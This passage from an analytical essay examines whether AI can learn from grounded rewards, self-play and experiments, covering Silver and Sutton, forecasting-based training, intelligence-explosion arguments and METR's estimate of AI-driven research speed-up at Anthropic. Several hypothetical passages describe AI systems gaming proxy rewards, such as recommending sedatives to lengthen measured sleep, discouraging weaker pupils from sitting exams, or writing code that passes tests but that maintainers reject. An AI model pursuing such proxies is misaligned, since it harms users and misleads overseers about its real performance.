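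Silver and Sutton make a similar point about ways of thinking. An AI system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits. People moved beyond such explanations by doing experiments. If a system had learned only to match people's opinions, nothing in its training would have led it to do the same.

They propose grounded rewards, which come from the effects of an action on the world. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor could learn from exam results. People can still supply the reward if they have experienced the result. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, but an expert who rates the recipe is judging the cake in advance.

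No single measurement would suit every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses measurements and combines them into a reward based on the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and step count. The network would then adjust the reward based on how satisfied users said they were, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

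AlphaZero and similar self-play systems learned in simulators with one precisely defined reward. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in their essay that such agents "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems with many loosely defined goals. They expect new agents to do so because these can use computers as people do and reason about a wide range of problems, but the essay reports no experiment that tests this prediction.

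### Heart rates and exam results

The health assistant shows how difficult grounded rewards can be to use. Suppose a piece of advice adds ten minutes to a person's sleep, which otherwise varies from night to night with a standard deviation of an hour. To detect the difference at two standard errors, the assistant would have to compare n nights with the advice and n without it, where

2 × 60 × √(2/n) = 10

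This gives n = 288, or 576 nights in total. Testing one small piece of advice would therefore take about 19 months, whereas an AlphaZero training game gave a definite result within minutes.

Pooling results from thousands of users would reduce the noise but not the delay. Advice that prevents heart disease may take 20 years to show a benefit. The assistant also sees only the results of the advice it gave, so it has to try alternatives to learn how well they work, and some experiments with medical advice would harm people.

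Grounded rewards remove the judge's prediction errors, but even an accurate measurement can be only a proxy for what the user wants. Sedatives can lengthen sleep and beta blockers lower the resting heart rate, so an assistant that maximised these measurements might recommend both drugs to a healthy person. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals also includes profit and "likes", which companies can increase in ways that leave their customers worse off.

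Exam results have similar problems. A pupil may have several hundred lessons before one exam, and the mark also depends on how well the pupil slept and which questions came up. The tutor could raise marks by drilling past papers without teaching the pupil to hold a conversation in Spanish. If the tutor's reward were the average mark of those who sat the exam, it could also raise that average by discouraging weaker pupils from taking it.

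Silver and Sutton answer that users will complain and the reward will change, though they accept that this can't guarantee a good match with what people want. This should work for harm that people notice quickly, such as feeling groggy every morning. It helps much less when the harm is slow or hard to trace. They also acknowledge that real-world trials take time, and suggest that this delay may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

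Grounded rewards are much more promising when results arrive quickly, mistakes do little harm and the measurement is close to the real goal. One of the essay's examples of successful reinforcement learning is data-centre cooling, where energy use is easy to measure and is most of what the operator wants to reduce.

### Training on events that have already happened

Forecasting is an open-ended task for which the world eventually supplies an exact score. If a model gives an event a probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, a standard measure of error is the Brier score, (p − o)². When the true probability is q, the average score is

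q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is smallest when p equals q. A model therefore scores best by giving the most accurate probability it can, and scores worse if it exaggerates its confidence.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used real outcomes to train a 14-billion-parameter model. The questions came from a prediction market, and the model read news headlines from before each result. After training, it was at least as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1 model, and its probabilities matched how often events happened much more closely. In simulated betting on the market, it returned more than 10%.

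This is good evidence that a language model can learn from noisy real events without anyone judging its reasoning. The score came from how the events turned out, although the model still depended on human text for its pretraining, questions and headlines. The profit is weaker evidence, because real bets could have moved the market's prices.

The noise was considerable. Suppose the true probability of each event is 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.01, and detecting it at two standard errors would take about 340 independent questions.

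Forecasting also avoids the two worst problems with advice. Developers can train a model on past events without waiting for results, as long as the model hasn't had access to those results. And because a forecast doesn't normally change the event, they can score every forecast the model might have made against the same outcome. Medical records, by contrast, contain the result of the treatment a patient received, but not what would have happened with another one.

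### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to rely on human data even less than the essay suggests. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, say the system will have "No pre-training. No imitation." It is supposed to learn everything from basic movement to scientific discovery through its own experience. Index Ventures, another investor, also describes learning without human data in *The Superlearner*, and expects a successful system to rediscover language, science and mathematics, then go beyond them.

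The company's $1.1 billion funding round was the largest first round ever raised in Europe, according to Kahn. The British government's fund, Sovereign AI (2026), is investing alongside the state-owned British Business Bank but has not published the amount. The fund also gives Ineffable access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

Investors take the idea seriously, but their money does not show that it works. Constantin (2026) reported in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that the company was ten months old in September and had no product. It also does not appear to have published any research results. Three of the people it has since named as cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which was first trained on human games.

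Constantin describes agents that will learn inside simulated worlds. This would make practice fast and safe, but it brings back the gap between simulation and reality, which Silver and Sutton say earlier agents failed to overcome. The designers will also have to build worlds where an agent with no pretraining can find something useful by chance. Language is especially difficult because, as in Diplomacy, agents that practised only with each other would have no reason to speak English. They would have to learn it from people at some point.

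The forecasting company FutureSearch gives a 33% chance that Ineffable's first result will be in games or simulated environments, an 18% chance that it will be in mathematics, and a 23% chance that there will be no result by the end of 2028. Success in another game would add little to what AlphaZero has already shown. An agent that learned in simulation and then gave people useful advice would be much stronger evidence for Silver's approach.

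## AI research: whether a laboratory could train itself as AlphaZero did

An AI company can often test an idea for training a model within hours, on computers it already has, while testing advice about sleep can take more than a year. An intelligence explosion would require AI to get better at AI research in particular, because each improvement could then help produce the next. If AI research were enough like Go, a laboratory could train its models without more human data by letting them run experiments and rewarding them for the ones that produced better models.

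### The five conditions in AI research

AlphaZero had an exact simulator that took little compute to run. AI research doesn't need a simulator for small experiments, because a researcher can test a new training method by training a small model with it. The result follows entirely from the program and the training data, much as the value of a Go position follows from the rules. A computer can therefore find it without new information about the outside world, but it can't find the result of a drug trial that way.

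Experiments on large models are very expensive, so researchers try most ideas on small ones first. The small model serves as an approximate simulator of the large one, but a method that works at one size may fail at another. A laboratory that picks the best of many small-scale results will tend to choose methods that work better on small models than on large ones, much as training in a driving simulator favours policies that perform better in the simulator than on the road.

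A program can easily score the result by rule. It can measure how well the new model predicts text it hasn't seen, or count its correct answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Both numbers are exact, but they are proxy rewards, because the laboratory wants a model that does real work well.

Research has no opponent to keep the problems at the right difficulty. A laboratory can compare each new model with its best earlier one, but this only raises the standard over time. The laboratory doesn't need the guarantee that self-play has in two-player zero-sum games, because the result of a training run doesn't depend on another player's choices. The lack of a guarantee would matter if the finished model had to negotiate with people, as in Diplomacy.

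Random attempts at AI research reach an outcome that can be scored only if they build on work people have already done. Changing one setting in a working program nearly always produces a score, but people wrote the program, and the AI that suggests the change has learned from human text.

### How many experiments a budget buys

AlphaGo Zero's longer run produced 29 million scored games in 40 days, or more than eight a second. A laboratory that set aside 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for a year of experiments would have 876 million chip-hours. These would cost about $2.2 billion at $2.50 an hour, the price that *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses for a test of how well AI chooses experiments.

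| Size of each experiment | Chip-hours | Experiments in a year | Time to run 29 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip for 40 hours | 40 | 21.9 million | 1.3 years |
| 100 chips for a day | 2,400 | 365,000 | 79 years |
| 1,000 chips for a week | 168,000 | 5,200 | 5,600 years |
| A training run the size of Grok 4's | 347 million | 2.5 | 11.5 million years |

The last row assumes that the run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The laboratory comes close to AlphaGo Zero's number of games with the smallest experiments but falls far short with experiments on large models.

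Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A laboratory can run thousands of 40-hour experiments at once, but it can finish only 219 a year in a series where each builds on the last.

Comparing the number of attempts alone is unfair, because a game of Go gives the learner only a result, while a training run produces detailed measurements that can show why a method failed. People also learn to do research from far fewer attempts. Someone who ran three experiments a day for 30 years would finish about 33,000. The cost of experiments prevents a laboratory from copying AlphaZero's method at large scale, but it doesn't prevent AI from learning to do research. To do so, AI has to learn much more from each experiment than AlphaZero did from each game, and so far it has done this by starting with what people already know.

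### Yudkowsky and Hanson on the lesson of Go

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether one AI system could quickly become more capable than the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued in October 2017 that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his view that one could. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the piece.

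As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson expected the basic design of an AI to matter less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised parts built by many companies. AlphaGo Zero seemed to contradict this. It discarded the tactics and standard sequences that people had developed over centuries, and it played better without them. A single laboratory built it, with a simpler design than earlier versions. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far above human level, without any AI improving itself.

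Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn it. He suggested that sceptics might now claim instead that the wider world contains many facts AI can't learn quickly. He wanted them to state this assumption openly so that later evidence could test it.

Hanson had answered a similar argument in 2016, after Yudkowsky claimed the original AlphaGo's success as support for his predictions. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a Go program has a narrow range of abilities, like most software products. A small team's innovation can sometimes greatly improve a single product, but this is rare. An AI with near-human ability at almost every mental task that matters to an economy would have a range more like that of a whole nation, and nations improve through many small innovations that people share. Hanson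 therefore saw AlphaGo as no exception to the usual pattern. To change his mind, he wanted a dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI advance in larger and more general steps than other software. He took much the same view of AlphaGo Zero in 2017, accepting it as a useful new tool but doubting that simple, general tools would be enough for broad ability.

Hanson was right about the limits of what one game could show. AlphaZero could do without human knowledge of Go because it could work out something better from the rules, and few fields have such rules. The later history of AI also counts against Yudkowsky's remark that "our accumulated skills are crap", because AI systems became broadly capable by learning from an enormous record of those skills. But it also counts against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would come from complicated combinations of many tools, since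 language models use one fairly simple design for law, programming and mathematics.

### Reed's closed laboratory

More recently, Tom Reed argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI could not become superhuman in every field by improving itself inside a data centre. Reed is a former researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

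Reed begins by observing that AI gets good at what it practises. A language model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, says one engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single weakness observed in a leading model. Reed thinks companies would not need to fix weaknesses one at a time if practice generalised well.

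Reed adds that for most jobs, the necessary practice material doesn't exist. The internet contains a great deal of writing about negotiation but very few complete records of actual negotiations. He compares training on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A learning method that needs a thousandth as much data doesn't help if no relevant data exists.

The laboratory could write its own simulations and tests, but it couldn't tell whether they matched the real task. Suppose a model designs a test of skill at running a restaurant, and its successor scores twice as well. Only opening a restaurant would show whether the successor had improved. Reed adds that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody, including the customers, knows how customers will respond to a new product, so a company can't get the answer from them in advance.

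Existing results count against the claim that AI improves only at what it practises. Absolute Zero's models practised only on small programs but also got better at mathematics. By 2026, models were proving famous theorems that had no existing proof to practise on. However, a computer can check the answers to all these tasks, and DeepSeek's results showed little transfer from such tasks to open-ended requests. Reed's examples include becoming president and designing a drone for the war in Ukraine, and success at mathematics is little evidence that AI could do either.

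Reed's argument is much less convincing when applied to AI research. He makes an exception for programming, because an AI company is its own customer and sees whether the code works. That reason also applies to much AI research. Even so, he told Transformer that research includes many skills that take real experience to learn, such as coordinating dozens of parallel projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. He also expects automated researchers to be worst at inventing fundamentally new approaches.

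### Davidson's learning algorithms

Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies how society might handle very advanced AI, gives the opposite answer in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He agrees that today's AI needs too much data to learn every job. But in his scenario, AI first becomes superhuman at AI research, then invents a learning algorithm that needs no more experience than a person does.

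Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network for either game. The transformer, the network design behind language models, began as a way to process text and also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use that ability to study string theory. A laboratory could therefore develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and keep the version that transferred best. If the algorithm worked on both mathematics and accounting software, Davidson would expect it to work on most jobs.

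Davidson accepts that a shortage of human data would slow this process down. Companies now improve their training data by paying experts for demonstrations or by having models rebuild software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. He expects this to slow every later stage by about the same proportion, so each stage could still be shorter than the one before.

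Suppose three successive stages would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the handicap doubles each time, multiplying the three stages by 1.5, 3 and 6, every stage takes 18 months and the acceleration disappears. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. He argues that it would, because no stage above human level has human examples to draw on, so each faces the same difficulty. This argument is stronger for the supply of examples than for checking them, which may get harder as the work moves further beyond what people understand.

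AI's own discoveries would create another data problem. Language models are trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about the transformer, but a new technique would have no such literature. Forethought suggests that a laboratory could generate varied examples for each discovery, though this would take extra resources. AlphaZero never faced this problem, because its games supplied fresh examples of every new strategy. Davidson would be surprised if these data problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long. He worries more that some improvements work only with more computing power, which could prevent the acceleration altogether.

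### What AlphaZero says about transfer

AlphaZero supports Davidson less than it seems to. Go, chess and shogi have different rules but all meet the same five conditions, so AlphaZero's success shows only that the algorithm transfers among games of that kind. When researchers moved to other games, they had to change it. Hidden pieces undermined its tree search in Stratego, and in Diplomacy they had to add human games to self-play so that the program could learn other players' conventions. A similar search did not work for DeepSeek's language model.

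Nearly every system that followed kept the more general ideas, such as neural networks, learning from outcomes and various kinds of self-play. The transformer is a better example for Davidson than AlphaZero because it works on very different kinds of data.

AlphaZero still needed data to learn each new game, though, and it generated that data by playing against itself, starting from nothing. It also needed far more experience than a person does. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 20 years would finish 73,000, while AlphaZero played about 44 million. Davidson's scenario requires an algorithm that can learn several fields and can learn each from as little experience as a person has. AlphaZero's success at several games supports the first requirement but not the second.

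Davidson doesn't claim that AI would then need no human data. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras, which would provide about 300 years of experience per job within four months. Davidson and Reed disagree partly about how long it would take to collect such records. If Davidson is right, a few months of recordings would be enough for most jobs.

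### How well AI chooses experiments

The number of experiments a laboratory can run matters less if AI chooses them well. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on eight new research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI program wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding program under the same limits, and compared every model with the best human attempt at each problem.

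They defined the compute multiplier as

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score / hours the model needed to reach it

If the expert's best result took all 40 hours and a model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight problems and the results varied greatly between them.

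The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate hasn't increased. Models have therefore improved much faster at reaching an expert's result quickly than at surpassing it.

The models did this mostly with known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 final submissions by originality, and it judged that none contained an important part new to the research literature. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts found none either. The experts' submissions also contained no such inventions, so this isn't clearly a weakness compared with people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to produce one.

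The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. One leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment.

Part of the study bears directly on Reed's closed laboratory. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the model that a hidden test existed but not how it worked, and gave it no scores during the attempt. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the scores.

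Without a score to work from, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. So a better model can partly make up for a missing score, though here it could search the internet for suitable data.

A model that could predict results would also need fewer experiments, much as MuZero's learned model reduced its need for exact calculations. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the estimated limit set by random variation. The researchers extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

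### Who chooses the problem

Before any model began, people spent about 30 hours on each TasteVal problem, supplied the data and decided what counted as a good result. The models had already learned from human text and could look up human research during an attempt. TasteVal measures how efficiently AI can pursue a goal that people have set, which is similar to AlphaProof trying to prove a theorem it has been given.

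Choosing a worthwhile goal is a separate skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, as judged by experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while people agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error is about five points, so the model was only slightly better than chance.

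Human data may be the quickest way to teach a model to judge research ideas. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* that 11 leading models barely beat chance at judging the quality of research ideas in management. Models did much better after training on journals' decisions about which papers to publish. But a model trained this way learns what editors accept, and editors can overlook good ideas.

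Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often treat choosing problems and choosing experiments as one skill. Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The estimated chance that better research judgement alone would make progress self-accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that choosing problems improves as fast as choosing experiments. In a second model, the result depended on AI running the whole laboratory. Self-sustaining progress became much harder to achieve when a third of research spending still went to human researchers.

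### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In software, an exact score can differ greatly from what people want. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, and a solution passes if the changed program passes a set of tests. According to Reed, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic grading accepts. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, duplicate something the project already has or break an untested feature.

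Suppose one model passes 60% of the tests and maintainers would accept half of its passing solutions. A later model passes 80%, but maintainers would accept only three eighths of its passing solutions. The score has risen by 20 points, but the share of solutions that maintainers would accept is still 30%. A laboratory that looked only at the score would think it had made a large advance.

Reed's figure doesn't show how often maintainers would reject human work that passes the same tests, so the gap may not be entirely a failing of AI. The figure also measures whether maintainers of outside projects accept the code, and each project has its own conventions. A laboratory's engineers can reject bad code and train the AI on their decisions. That would narrow the gap, but by adding human judgement.

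### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

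By one estimate, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it progress would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

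Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could miss the acceleration and see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress.

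Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR saw it and was free to publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check how METR reached them.

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. If growth in training runs does not speed up, better methods must contribute three units to double the total from two to four, so researchers have to improve methods three times as fast.

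Improving methods takes both researchers' work, L, and computing for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives

rate of improvement ∝ √(L × C)

With C unchanged, tripling the rate of progress requires nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about ten times as much, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. By the same formula, research differs from AlphaZero's training because thinking can't fully replace experiments, so nine times as much thinking produces only three times as much progress.

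An estimate based on code is lower. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but METR (2026) points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time and the other half had not sped up, the same kind of formula would give √8, or about 2.8, times as much output.

These results support Davidson on one important point, that AI can speed up its own development before it has mastered most other jobs. They provide less evidence about whether it could do so alone. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, which implies that people were still leading it in 2026. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

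The acceleration also involved new human data. According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over the past two years to billions of dollars a year. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for several of them, says the need for human expertise severely limits how fast it can work. To train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, his company needs to hire people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the number of such people is limited.
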